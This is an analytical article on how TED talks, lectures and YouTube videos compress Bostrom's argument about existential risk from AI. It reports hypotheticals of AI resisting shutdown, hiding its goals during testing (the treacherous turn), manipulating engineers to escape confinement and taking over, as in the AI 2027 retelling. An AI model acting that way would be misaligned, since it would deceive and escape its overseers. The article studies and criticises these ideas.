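# Popular media coverage of existential risk from AI and its effect on public understanding

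## What philosophers meant by existential risk from AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler alluded to machines dominating humanity. The mathematicians Alan Turing, in 1950, and Norbert Wiener, in 1960, warned of machines that might take control or pursue purposes their makers did not intend. After 2000 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the modern form of the idea in informal writing, much of it online, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, turned it into a systematic argument. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) divides the credit this way and treats Bostrom as the representative of the whole tradition.

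Since about 2015, lectures, online videos, magazine features and news reports have brought the idea of existential risk from AI to a mass audience. Most of that coverage uses "existential" to mean that everybody dies. Bostrom used the word more broadly, and he based his conclusion about AI on several separate claims, any of which a reader might accept or reject. Readers therefore need his original definition and argument to judge what popular coverage keeps and drops.

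### The definition and its four classes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger: one person, a local population or the whole world. Intensity is whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). Endurable risks include car theft (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). Terminal risks include a fatal car crash (personal) and genocide (local). Existential risks are both global and terminal. If one occurred, it would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

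Bostrom's definition excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan or a Nazi-style regime that lasts for a decade. The term "existential risk" describes how bad an outcome would be, and implies only that people cannot yet rule it out, however unlikely it is. Bostrom therefore counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, though physicists now know that it could not have done so. In 2002 he gave a "subjective opinion" that the chance of an existential disaster was at least 25%, but that figure covered every cause, from engineered viruses to nuclear war.

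Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* kept the definition almost unchanged and divided existential catastrophes into four classes. It based the classes on "technological maturity", roughly the stage at which a civilisation is close to the greatest productive power and control over nature it could feasibly achieve.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
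- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches it, but in a form that is dismally and irreversibly defective.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

Only the first class requires that humanity die out early. Bostrom's 2002 paper already described a case in which people survive: a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to take over the world. Billions of people might go on living, some of them comfortably, in a world that reflected the group's own values and that nobody could ever reform. By Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe. The paper also lists badly programmed superintelligence twice, once among the disasters that kill everyone and once among those in which a system takes over and imposes its faulty goals on a surviving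 world.

The artist and researcher Dejan Grba criticizes the breadth of the definition in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI. He objects that the definition puts nuclear holocaust in the same category as a sustainable and fair society that makes no further major technological progress. That is a reasonable reading of the stagnation class. Whether such a society would be a catastrophe depends on how much a person values what it could have become, while almost everyone already agrees that extinction would be bad. This may be one reason popular accounts so readily reduce the idea to extinction.

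### Why Bostrom put these risks first

The case for prioritizing existential risk starts from a comparison in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would also prevent all later generations from existing.

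Bostrom's 2013 paper attaches numbers to this. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. At roughly a century per life, the number of possible future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

If an action lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸), the expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom treats this figure as cautious because it leaves out people who might live beyond the Earth.

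The same calculation for the roughly eight billion people alive today gives an expected gain of about 80 lives. Almost all of the original result therefore comes from people who do not yet exist, and it holds only if a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. It also assumes that someone can tell whether an action lowers the probability by a hundred-millionth, has no effect or makes matters slightly worse, which would be hard to judge. Grba traces this reasoning to total utilitarianism, which adds up welfare across all lives, and to strong longtermism, which prioritizes the far future in deciding what to do now. A person can reject both and still want to prevent the death of everyone now living. The calculation applies equally well to asteroids, so Bostrom needed a different argument to show that AI in particular is a large source of existential risk.

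### The five-step argument

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, develops that argument over several chapters. It comes down to five steps:

1. People can build superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field.
2. High intelligence can serve almost any final goal, so great ability does not guarantee good aims. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
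3. Most final goals give a system reason to gain resources and to resist shutdown. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. The first superintelligence may gain enough power to overcome all opposition, in which case humanity gets no second try.
5. The loss would then extend to humanity's whole future, beyond the people alive at the time.

The first step comes mostly from the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage that Bostrom quotes, Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Bostrom adopted this mechanism, but he states in the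 preface to *Superintelligence* that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he calls superintelligence only "somewhat likely" to arrive this century. Grba complains that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge. The book has a chapter on possible routes, including the computer emulation of a human brain, but it offers no blueprint for any of them.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) illustrates the claim about goals with an imagined graph that has intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Nearly every point on the graph represents a possible mind. One might be brilliant at planning and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The claim is worrying partly because programmers would find such a goal easier to specify than anything resembling human values.

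Instrumental convergence, an idea Bostrom developed from two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, explains why a goal as harmless as counting sand could be dangerous. A system cannot finish counting if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, and it can count and check better with more computers. It therefore has reason to protect itself, keep its goal intact and acquire resources, even if it has no fear of death or love of power. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that these resources include ones people depend on. Popular accounts often repeat Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

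The best-known illustration is an AI that runs a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth, then much of the observable universe, into paperclips. Bostrom argues that even an AI with the goal of making exactly one million would keep consuming resources, because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. It might have miscounted, some of the clips might be faulty, or its memory might be wrong. Each recount and each additional computer used for checking would raise the probability of success by a tiny amount, and nothing in the goal would make stopping the better choice. Bostrom acknowledges that the example assumes an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value and whose goal includes no penalty for side effects. Grba replies that software built for a fixed purpose would have no reason to adopt domination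 as its ultimate aim, but this does not address Bostrom's argument, which treats domination only as a means.

The fourth step is the most sensitive to circumstances. Bostrom works through a case in which an AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. Progress is fairly steady for nine months. Then the system passes a "crossover point", after which its own work drives most of its improvement, and it covers the remaining distance in three months. If the nearest rival is six months behind, it does not reach its own crossover point until month fifteen, three months after the leading project has reached strong superintelligence. The leader could use that interval to disable its competitors and make its position permanent. If the transition instead took decades, Bostrom considers it highly likely that several projects would go through it concurrently, and the claim that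 humanity gets only one chance would be much weaker.

Bostrom uses the idea of a "treacherous turn" to argue that developers may not be able to catch a dangerous system by testing it first. He sets out the idea in a passage that also circulates online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A system with bad goals that understands its situation has reason to behave well for as long as people can still stop it, so safe and unsafe systems would both produce reassuring test results. The argument is strong, but it leaves its supporters with very little that they could accept as evidence of safety.

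If a superintelligence could prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its goals, the first mistake would be irreversible. By definition, irreversibility separates an existential catastrophe from an ordinary one.

Bostrom hedges the whole argument heavily. In the preface, he concedes that many of the book's points are "probably wrong" and points out how often he uses the words "might" and "possibly". The philosopher Gregor Betz is similarly cautious in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), a formal map of the argument. He calls existential catastrophe a "plausible" default outcome of an intelligence explosion, meaning the outcome to expect if nobody succeeds in preventing it, and calls the explosion itself "a serious possibility". Yet Betz takes existential catastrophe to mean the extinction of human civilization, so even a careful academic summary leaves out most of Bostrom's four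 classes.

### Would a superintelligence know better?

Many readers object that a mind far wiser than ours would surely see that turning people into paperclips is wrong. If intelligence brings moral insight, and moral insight motivates whoever has it to act morally, then the orthogonality thesis is false and the rest of the argument loses its basis.

Bostrom replies without denying that moral truths exist. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he borrows an example from Parfit to show that someone can have this skill without being fully rational. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he can still plan perfectly well. In the same way, a machine might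 lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires and still plan better than any human. *Superintelligence* adds the case of an AI whose programmers wrote the goal "make us happy", which could understand what they meant and still pursue what they wrote.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon pressed the objection further in a 2022 paper, saying that the argument uses two notions of intelligence. The claim that machines will surpass humanity relies on general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on which goals are worth having, whereas the orthogonality thesis relies on the narrower skill of planning. A defender can answer that a system able to reflect on its goals would still have to judge any change by the goals it already had, and most changes would then look like failure. This seems enough to show that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, but it does not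 show that one is likely, because the orthogonality thesis covers which minds could exist and not which ones developers' methods tend to produce.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In Bostrom's scenario, the disaster has a single cause and comes quickly. Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society over years. Eventually, a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

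Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through networked appliances, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms threatens humanity by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and governments cannot restore order because, after years of fabricated media, the public no longer believes them. Countries absorbed in their own emergencies fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

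The two hypotheses differ in how the damage spreads. A superintelligence would affect every system at once, without resistance. In the accumulative case, each AI application harms only a few sectors, but the harms worsen one another, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. This requires no superintelligence at any stage, so the first four steps of Bostrom's argument are unnecessary and only the loss of the future remains. Bostrom's definition still allows for this route. The 2002 paper includes a category of "whimpers", in which a highly advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what people value.

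Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. She replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can now become a global one. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, as it must be to meet the definition. A thought experiment cannot supply the missing evidence, and Kasirzadeh herself calls for simulations and for monitoring of the thresholds involved.

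The distinction affects which news stories count as coverage of existential risk. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had just left Google, told CNN that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". His division makes sense on the decisive view, but a report about deepfakes or automated surveillance may describe an early stage of the same danger if the accumulative view is right.

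### Frames, agenda-setting and salience

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom suggested that popular media may distort people's sense of these risks through a "good-story bias." Films and novels make some futures feel familiar, so audiences may overrate scenarios that make good stories, such as heroes fighting off robot warriors, and underrate a sudden extinction with no heroes. Grba argues that eager news coverage spreads and sensationalizes speculation about AI. Both claims are conjectures about media effects, which neither author measures. Researchers who do measure these effects rely on three concepts.

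A report's frame is what it treats as the problem, the cause, the people responsible and the remedy. The political scientist Robert Entman defined framing in similar terms in 1993. If a company discovered that its new model had deceived its testers, one newspaper might present this as a machine slipping out of human control and quote someone who wants research to stop. Another might present it as a firm cutting corners to beat its rivals and quote someone who wants stricter inspections. Both reports could be entirely accurate, but their readers would come away with different ideas of what had gone wrong.

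Agenda-setting is the tendency of people to think an issue is more important when the media cover it more. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in 1972, after interviewing 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking of the main issues correlated with the news media's emphasis at about 0.97. This correlation could not establish whether the coverage influenced the voters or the voters influenced the coverage. In the 1980s Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder addressed this by editing television newscasts, and found that viewers who saw more stories about a problem came to rate it as more important.

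Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, and it is easy to confuse with worry. A person may tell a pollster that AI might wipe out humanity and that this frightens them, yet never mention AI when asked to name the country's most important problem. A question about AI prompts an opinion on a subject the pollster chose, while the open question lets people name whatever is already on their minds, so the two can produce very different results from the same public.

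## How short lectures compress the argument

TED, a nonprofit that films short conference talks and puts them online for free, gave existential risk some of its first large audiences. Its speakers usually have at most 18 minutes. Bostrom took several chapters of *Superintelligence* to argue from the possibility of superintelligence to the loss of humanity's future, so a TED speaker making the same argument has to cut most of it.

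Bostrom's *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* (2005) divides its 18 minutes between death, existential risk and the fact that life is seldom as wonderful as it could be. TED's website had counted 1,046,823 views of the talk by April 2024. His *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015) lasts sixteen and a half minutes and has at least 4.6 million views on TED's website and 2.7 million on YouTube. *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), by the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, lasts fourteen and a half minutes. It had 6,197,515 views on TED's website by May 2024, and YouTube lists 3.7 million. Yudkowsky's *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023), which TED released on 11 July 2023, runs for ten and a half minutes, but Yudkowsky spoke for less than six of them and answered the host's questions for the rest.

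These counts give only a rough sense of proportion, because they do not show how many people watched to the end and the website and YouTube figures may overlap. In August 2023, *The most popular TED Talks on Artificial Intelligence*, a list by the speakers' agency VBQ Speakers, ranked Harris's talk second with 6.1 million views, behind a cheerful talk about software that helps designers. His talk therefore gained at most about 100,000 views on the website over the next nine months, while AI was constantly in the news. Judging by their titles, only four of the 25 talks on the list are about whether people can keep control of AI, and one of them is a rebuttal. The agency searched by subject tag and missed Bostrom's 2015 talk, which would probably have come third.

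### Which steps the speakers kept

In the table, "argued" means that the speaker gave a reason for the step, and "asserted" that the speaker stated it without one.

| Talk | 1. People can build superintelligence | 2. Great ability does not guarantee good aims | 3. Most goals favour gaining resources and resisting shutdown | 4. It may overcome all opposition, leaving no second try | 5. The loss extends to humanity's whole future |
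|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2005 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Argued |
| Bostrom, 2015 | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Missing |
| Harris, 2016 | Argued | Asserted | Missing | Argued | Missing |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Asserted | Asserted | Missing from the talk, argued in the answers | Argued | Missing |

Bostrom argued for the fifth step in 2005 without mentioning AI at all. None of the three talks about AI contains it.

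Bostrom's 2015 talk is otherwise a fair summary of his book. For the first step, he compares brains with hardware: a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second while a transistor switches billions of times, and a brain has to fit inside a skull while a computer can fill a warehouse. For the third, he imagines an AI that turns the planet into a computer to help it solve a hard mathematical problem, and treats people as a threat because they might interrupt the work. He spends most of the fourth step on why locking the machine up might not work. Human hackers regularly find bugs in secure software, and they get into disconnected networks by persuading employees to hand over their passwords. A superintelligence might do the same, or fake a malfunction and manipulate the engineers who came to inspect it. In the book, the fourth step also depends on how far the leading project is ahead of its rivals,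 but Bostrom does not discuss rivals in the talk.

Harris supposes an AI no smarter than a team of university researchers but a million times faster, because electronic circuits are about a million times faster than biochemical ones. In a week it would do a million weeks of work, or roughly 20,000 years. A six-month lead over a competitor would then be worth 500,000 years of work, so Harris expects that even a rumour of such a machine could push Russia or China to do something desperate. His arithmetic is right, but he treats progress as if it consisted entirely of thinking. A machine testing a drug or building a factory would still have to wait for cells to grow or concrete to set.

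Harris's talk is weakest in the middle. He tells doubters that they must find a fault in one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. Someone could accept all three and conclude only that superintelligence will arrive one day, because none of them concerns its goals. Harris says that the slightest divergence between its goals and ours could destroy us, but that is close to the conclusion he needs to establish, and he supports it only with an analogy.

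Yudkowsky left the third step of the argument out of his talk and supplied it only when the host asked afterward why machines without envy or anger would turn on anybody. He answered in about a minute that an AI that wanted more and more of almost anything would need more and more material. He said it might kill everyone as a side effect, to prevent people from building a competitor, or by using up the Earth's chemical energy. Viewers who stopped watching when the talk ended missed this explanation.

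Later speakers were also surer of the outcome. Bostrom said in 2015 that people should not be confident of having the problem under control, but he called himself "fairly optimistic" that someone could solve it. Harris called his scenario terrifying and likely. Yudkowsky said that if humanity really tried to align a superintelligence under present conditions, everyone would die. The short format only partly explains these differences, since the three men hold different views and would disagree at any length. Bostrom wanted researchers to solve the control problem in advance, Harris wanted something like a Manhattan Project on safety, and Yudkowsky wanted an international ban on large training runs that states would enforce even at the risk of war.

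### What became of lost potential

In his 2005 TED talk, Bostrom defined existential risk broadly, as a threat to human survival or to the long-term potential of the species. But the probabilities he quoted were only for failing to survive the century, and the benefits he calculated were only for making extinction less likely. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 60 million lives among the six billion people then alive, or 10³² lives if humanity went on to colonise the Virgo supercluster. The larger figure implies 10³⁴ future lives in all, compared with the 10¹⁶ he used in 2013 when he confined the calculation to the Earth.

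The talk also understated the uncertainty. Bostrom told the audience to take the exact figures with a grain of salt, but he also said that everybody who had studied the matter agreed the risk was substantial, which referred to four studies, including his own. He said the philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity would not survive the century at 50%. Leslie's published figure, from 1996, was 30% over five centuries, or about 7% per century.

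Part of the missing idea appears later in the same talk under another name. Bostrom's third problem was that human life falls far short of what it could be, and he asked the audience to picture human experience as a small circle inside a much larger space of possible ways to live. A civilisation that never left the small circle would be in permanent stagnation, one of his four classes of existential catastrophe, but on stage he presented this as a separate problem. A forum post, *Nick Bostrom's TED talk and setting priorities*, objects to the ranking on other grounds, arguing that if this century fails to cure ageing or unhappiness, a later one can try again, whereas an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. That is a good summary of why Bostrom puts existential risk first, which the talk left out. One commenter replied that a speaker can fit only so much transhumanism into 18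 minutes.

Bostrom was more exact with specialists. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) records a lecture from the 2006 Singularity Summit, a meeting for people already interested in advanced AI, in which he began by classifying risks by scope, intensity and probability. In his 2015 TED talk, he used neither "existential risk" nor "extinction" and spoke instead of control and the fate of humanity. Yet his main example fits the wide definition of existential risk better than the narrow one, because the people in it survive. An AI with the goal of making humans smile takes over the world and wires up their faces to keep them grinning, and nobody can ever change the regime it imposes. He came closest to the fifth step at the end of the talk, when he imagined people a million years from now looking back on this century as the one that mattered.

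Harris said that even if the first superintelligence were perfectly safe and did exactly what its owners asked, a few trillionaires might own everything while the rest of the world starved. Bostrom would count such an order as an existential catastrophe if it could never end. Harris treated it as an economic and political problem, and a viewer would have no reason to connect it with the destruction he had described earlier. Yudkowsky's 2023 talk left out Bostrom's wider concept entirely. He spoke of everyone being dead, and TED's description of the talk refers only to killing us all and to extinction.

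### The village idiot, the smile and the ants

Each speaker relied on a few images where the book uses arguments. The images are good, and people who wrote about the talks tended to repeat them.

Bostrom begins with how most people picture intelligence, as a line with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein, or the physicist Ed Witten, at the other. He then shows a longer line on which AI starts at zero, takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse and many more to reach a chimpanzee, and then passes the village idiot and Witten almost at the same moment. The picture makes the first step vivid, and it makes the fourth seem likely too, since nobody would have long to react. Bostrom draws the line this way because Kanzi, an ape who learned 200 symbols, has a brain much like Witten's, and only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor, so the differences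 between them cannot be very complicated.

This gives some support to the claim that few changes separate an ape's mind from a physicist's. It doesn't show how long engineers would take to find those changes, but viewers can easily mistake a short distance on a slide for a short time. In the book, Bostrom considers a transition that lasts for decades, while on stage it takes "a few moments". The scale also encourages people to think of intelligence as a single quantity, but AI has not advanced in the order he drew. Language models passed professional examinations while robots still had trouble in cluttered rooms that a mouse could cross.

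The smiling AI illustrates the second step, with some of the third mixed in. While the system is weak, it makes people smile by telling jokes, but once it is powerful it finds that electrodes in their faces work better. Bostrom called this a cartoon example of a general point about any powerful process that maximises a badly chosen objective. He had just complained that every newspaper article about the future of AI carried the same sort of picture, and had asked people to think more abstractly than Hollywood does, yet his own example is a vivid picture too. Bostrom's machine understands what it is doing, and he thinks that nobody could write out everything people care about, but a listener may well decide that the machine is stupid or that its owners should have worded the request more carefully. The example is also a poor guide to how developers build current systems, which acquire their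 tendencies in training, without anyone giving them a one-sentence goal.

Harris chose ants to show that a machine could be deadly without being malicious. People do not hate ants, and sometimes step over them on the pavement, but builders destroy them without a second thought when an anthill is in the way. The analogy works well as a reply to films about evil robots, but it depends on the anthill being in the way, and Harris never explains why people would be in the way of a superintelligence. The missing explanation is instrumental convergence. Without it, a viewer may suppose that a large enough gap in intelligence is enough to cause contempt. In its description of the talk, TED makes this mistake easier by warning of something that may treat us as we treat ants, without mentioning any conflict of goals.

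Instead of making the full argument, Yudkowsky said that with more time he would explain why current methods cannot produce a superintelligence that likes people or simply follows orders. He summarized the reason by saying that rewarding a system for answers that human judges approve of does not give it good aims that last once it is cleverer than the judges. For the rest, he told the audience to search for his *List of Lethalities*, a long online essay. His summary draws attention to the second step, and is more useful than the smiling AI because it concerns how companies actually train their systems. But viewers still had to take the central premise on trust. Sympathetic viewers could come away thinking that experts had settled the question, and hostile ones that he had no argument.

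His analogy for the fourth step, a chess game, was better. He said he could not predict how a person would lose to the chess program Stockfish, because anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it does, but he could predict that Stockfish would win. This is a fair answer to people who demand a detailed story of the takeover. But the analogy also assumes that humans and the AI are already in a contest, that they want opposite things, and that both can see the state of the contest.

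Retellings of the talks preserved the images better than the reasoning. When Bostrom's 2015 talk went online, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge quoted the village idiot passage at length, along with his optimism about a solution. Haas (2015) quoted the same passage in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, but misreported the evidence. Bostrom had cited a survey in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Haas turned this into a forecast of superintelligence by those dates, leaving out the transition from one to the other, which is the subject of the argument. Davey (2016) repeated Harris's ant analogy in *Sam Harris TED Talk*. These organisations were sympathetic and their staff knew the subject, so ordinary viewers are unlikely to have remembered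 the talks more accurately.

### Whether more time restores the missing steps

By comparison, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave four Reith Lectures on BBC Radio 4 in 2021 under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. Each lasted most of an hour, including audience questions.

Russell used some of the time to improve the examples. He imagined a future climate conference that asks an AI to remove the acid from the oceans. The delegates know the story of King Midas, so they insist that the by-products be harmless and that no fish suffer. The AI finds a catalyst that meets every condition but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. Bostrom's example of the smiling AI invites the objection that the request should have been worded more carefully, but Russell's delegates did word theirs carefully. Russell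 also gave a present-day example, in which social media companies told their algorithms to maximise clicks. In his account, the algorithms learned to change users into people whose clicks were easier to predict. Researchers dispute how much of this has happened, but a listener can at least look into it.

In the last lecture he explained the third step by showing how a designer might avoid it. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it is instead unsure what people want and learns this from their behaviour, it has a reason to let them, because a person who reaches for the switch has probably seen that it is about to do something wrong. None of the TED talks in the table is as clear about the problem.

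The second and third lectures were about autonomous weapons and the future of work. Russell did not use the extra hours to argue that the first superintelligence would leave its rivals behind, or to count the lives that extinction would prevent. He needed neither argument, because his case for changing how people design AI holds whether the transition takes a week or fifty years. The fourth step therefore appears as a general worry about keeping power over more capable machines, and the fifth hardly appears.

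Russell had also given a TED talk in 2017. In about 17 minutes he covered King Midas, a robot that disables its off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, and an uncertain machine that lets people turn it off. The short talk already included the second and third steps, so the longer format gave him better examples and room for other dangers. Bostrom spoke for only two minutes longer than Harris but argued for twice as many steps, while Harris spent much of his time on the audience's failure to be frightened. A lecture's length seems to matter less than what the speaker thinks the audience needs, and TED speakers apparently did not think their audience needed the fifth step.

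### What the critics answered

Many AI researchers rejected the whole line of thought when these talks began to circulate. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported that prominent people in the field found his basic views implausible. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". The magazine added that AI systems could barely guide robots to open doors. That was a fair point in 2015, though it no longer is, but it did not answer Bostrom, who had said on stage that AI was nowhere near human ability.

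TED also published a reply, in which Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, urged viewers not to fear superintelligent AI. It had 2.9 million views by August 2023, a little under half of Harris's total. Booch considered the existential threat unlikely and said that people would teach such systems to share human values rather than program the values in. Bostrom had proposed much the same thing a year earlier, but the two disagreed about whether it would be hard. Bostrom thought it required solving technical problems that nobody had solved, and that the values would have to hold in untested situations. A viewer who saw only the titles of their talks would miss that they agreed on the approach.

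Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made the most thorough attack in an October 2016 conference talk in Zagreb called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He opened with the first atomic test, an example Bostrom also uses, and agreed that the physicists had been right to run their checks. He then set out the case for superintelligence more fully than Harris had, including the claims that many kinds of mind are possible and that a machine could redesign itself. After that, he made several kinds of argument against it.

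Cegłowski's funniest objections are examples in which being cleverer than an animal is evidently not enough to control it. Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, and the Australian army largely failed when it used machine guns against emus in 1932. These examples weaken the village idiot scale, on which one mind simply overtakes another. They weaken the fourth step as Bostrom states it less, because people as a species do control where cats and emus live, and Bostrom made the same point about chimpanzees. Cegłowski replies that this control comes from a whole civilisation, and that a genius alone on a desert island would achieve very little. A single machine in a laboratory might resemble that genius, but thousands of copies with access to the internet and to people's money would be much less isolated.

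He also doubted that clever minds must be ambitious, citing a very bright former roommate who spent his time lying around. Bostrom's second step already allows for such a mind. The objection has some force against the third step, since Bostrom concedes that his paperclip example assumes a machine that never treats any amount as enough. But one roommate is weak evidence about whether developers are likely to build relentless or easygoing systems, which is an engineering question.

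Cegłowski's strongest objection to Harris concerns learning. Human minds take years to develop, through contact with a world that moves at its own pace, so a faster processor would not necessarily bring 20,000 years of progress in a week. He added that the AI of 2016 owed its success to large amounts of data and showed no sign of rewriting itself, though this could not show what later systems would do.

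One of his arguments supports the other side. He said that programmers cannot even make a secure webcam, so nobody should expect them to write flawless morality into a machine at the first attempt. Yudkowsky would agree. Programmers' fallibility is a reason to doubt the remedy, but it also makes the danger greater if the first three steps are right.

In the second half of the talk, Cegłowski turned from the premises to the people who believed them. He asked his audience to notice that these were rich, clever men who expected to live forever, thought they might be living in a simulation, and had concluded that the most important work was the sort they already enjoyed. If a stranger in robes has an ingenious proof that you should join his commune, you may reasonably walk away before you have found the mistake. This is a poor answer to *Superintelligence*, because the book states its premises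 and anyone can examine them, but it is a more reasonable response to the talks. Yudkowsky's six-minute talk gave viewers a conclusion and the name of an essay, and unless they read the essay, they had little to judge by except Yudkowsky himself.

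## How online videos turn the argument into a story

Anyone who wants to explain existential risk on YouTube has to give people a reason to stay, because a bored viewer can leave within seconds. A video can be as long as its makers like, but they can't count on the seated audience that a TED speaker has for up to 18 minutes.

Some video makers explain one idea at a time. Robert Miles, who has made explainers about AI safety for about ten years, has separate videos on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. These are the second and third steps of Bostrom's argument, which Harris and Yudkowsky covered only briefly on stage. Rational Animations explains similar ideas in cartoons. Kurzgesagt, a German studio whose English-language science channel has about 24 million subscribers, brought the subject to a general audience with *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024).

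Other videos tell a story about how the catastrophe might unfold. Several of the most successful retell *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In 2026, a feature documentary in which a film-maker looks for answers on the audience's behalf also reached cinemas.

An explainer can argue properly for one step of the argument and leave out the rest, whereas a scenario has to include most of the steps because its plot depends on them. But the scenario's writers can move from one step to the next without giving a reason.

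### How 80,000 Hours made its AI 2027 video

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, started a YouTube channel called AI in Context in 2025. Its first long video, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), came out on 9 July. In it, Aric Floyd, a former actor, tells the story of *AI 2027* using pieces on a board.

In the story, an American company builds a series of AI agents that do more and more of its research, so that each version speeds up work on the next. China steals one of the models and races to catch up. The fourth version develops its own aims during training and hides them. When staff find evidence of this, a small committee must choose between slowing down and keeping the company's lead. In one ending, the committee presses on and the AI eventually kills everybody. In the other, the committee slows down and has the system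 rebuilt so that humans can control it, which leaves a handful of people with more power than anyone has ever had.

This covers more of Bostrom's argument than the short talks did. The race brings back the rivals that his 2015 talk left out of the fourth step, and the gentler ending covers part of his wider definition of existential risk, which includes permanent rule by a small group.

Chana Messinger (2025), who works on the channel, reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that the team took about nine weeks to make the video: three or four to write the script, three days to film and four and a half weeks to edit. The team spent about $50,000 directly, and some 450 hours of staff time brought the total cost to roughly $160,000. They had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but by December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours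 of watch time. Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* that it had passed 10 million views by March 2026.

Messinger's explanations for the video's success include the film-like lighting and sets, Floyd's manner, the emotional ending and people's desire to find out how a story ends. The organisation also helped the video get started by announcing it to more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025). These explanations are guesses about a single success, and the best evidence for any of them comes from other people's videos on the same scenario. The BBC World Service's *AI2027: Is this how AI might destroy humanity?* did unusually well for the BBC, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did about eight times as well as her average. The presenters, budgets and channels all differed, so the scenario itself probably drew much of the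 audience. The BBC's title mentions only the ending in which everyone dies.

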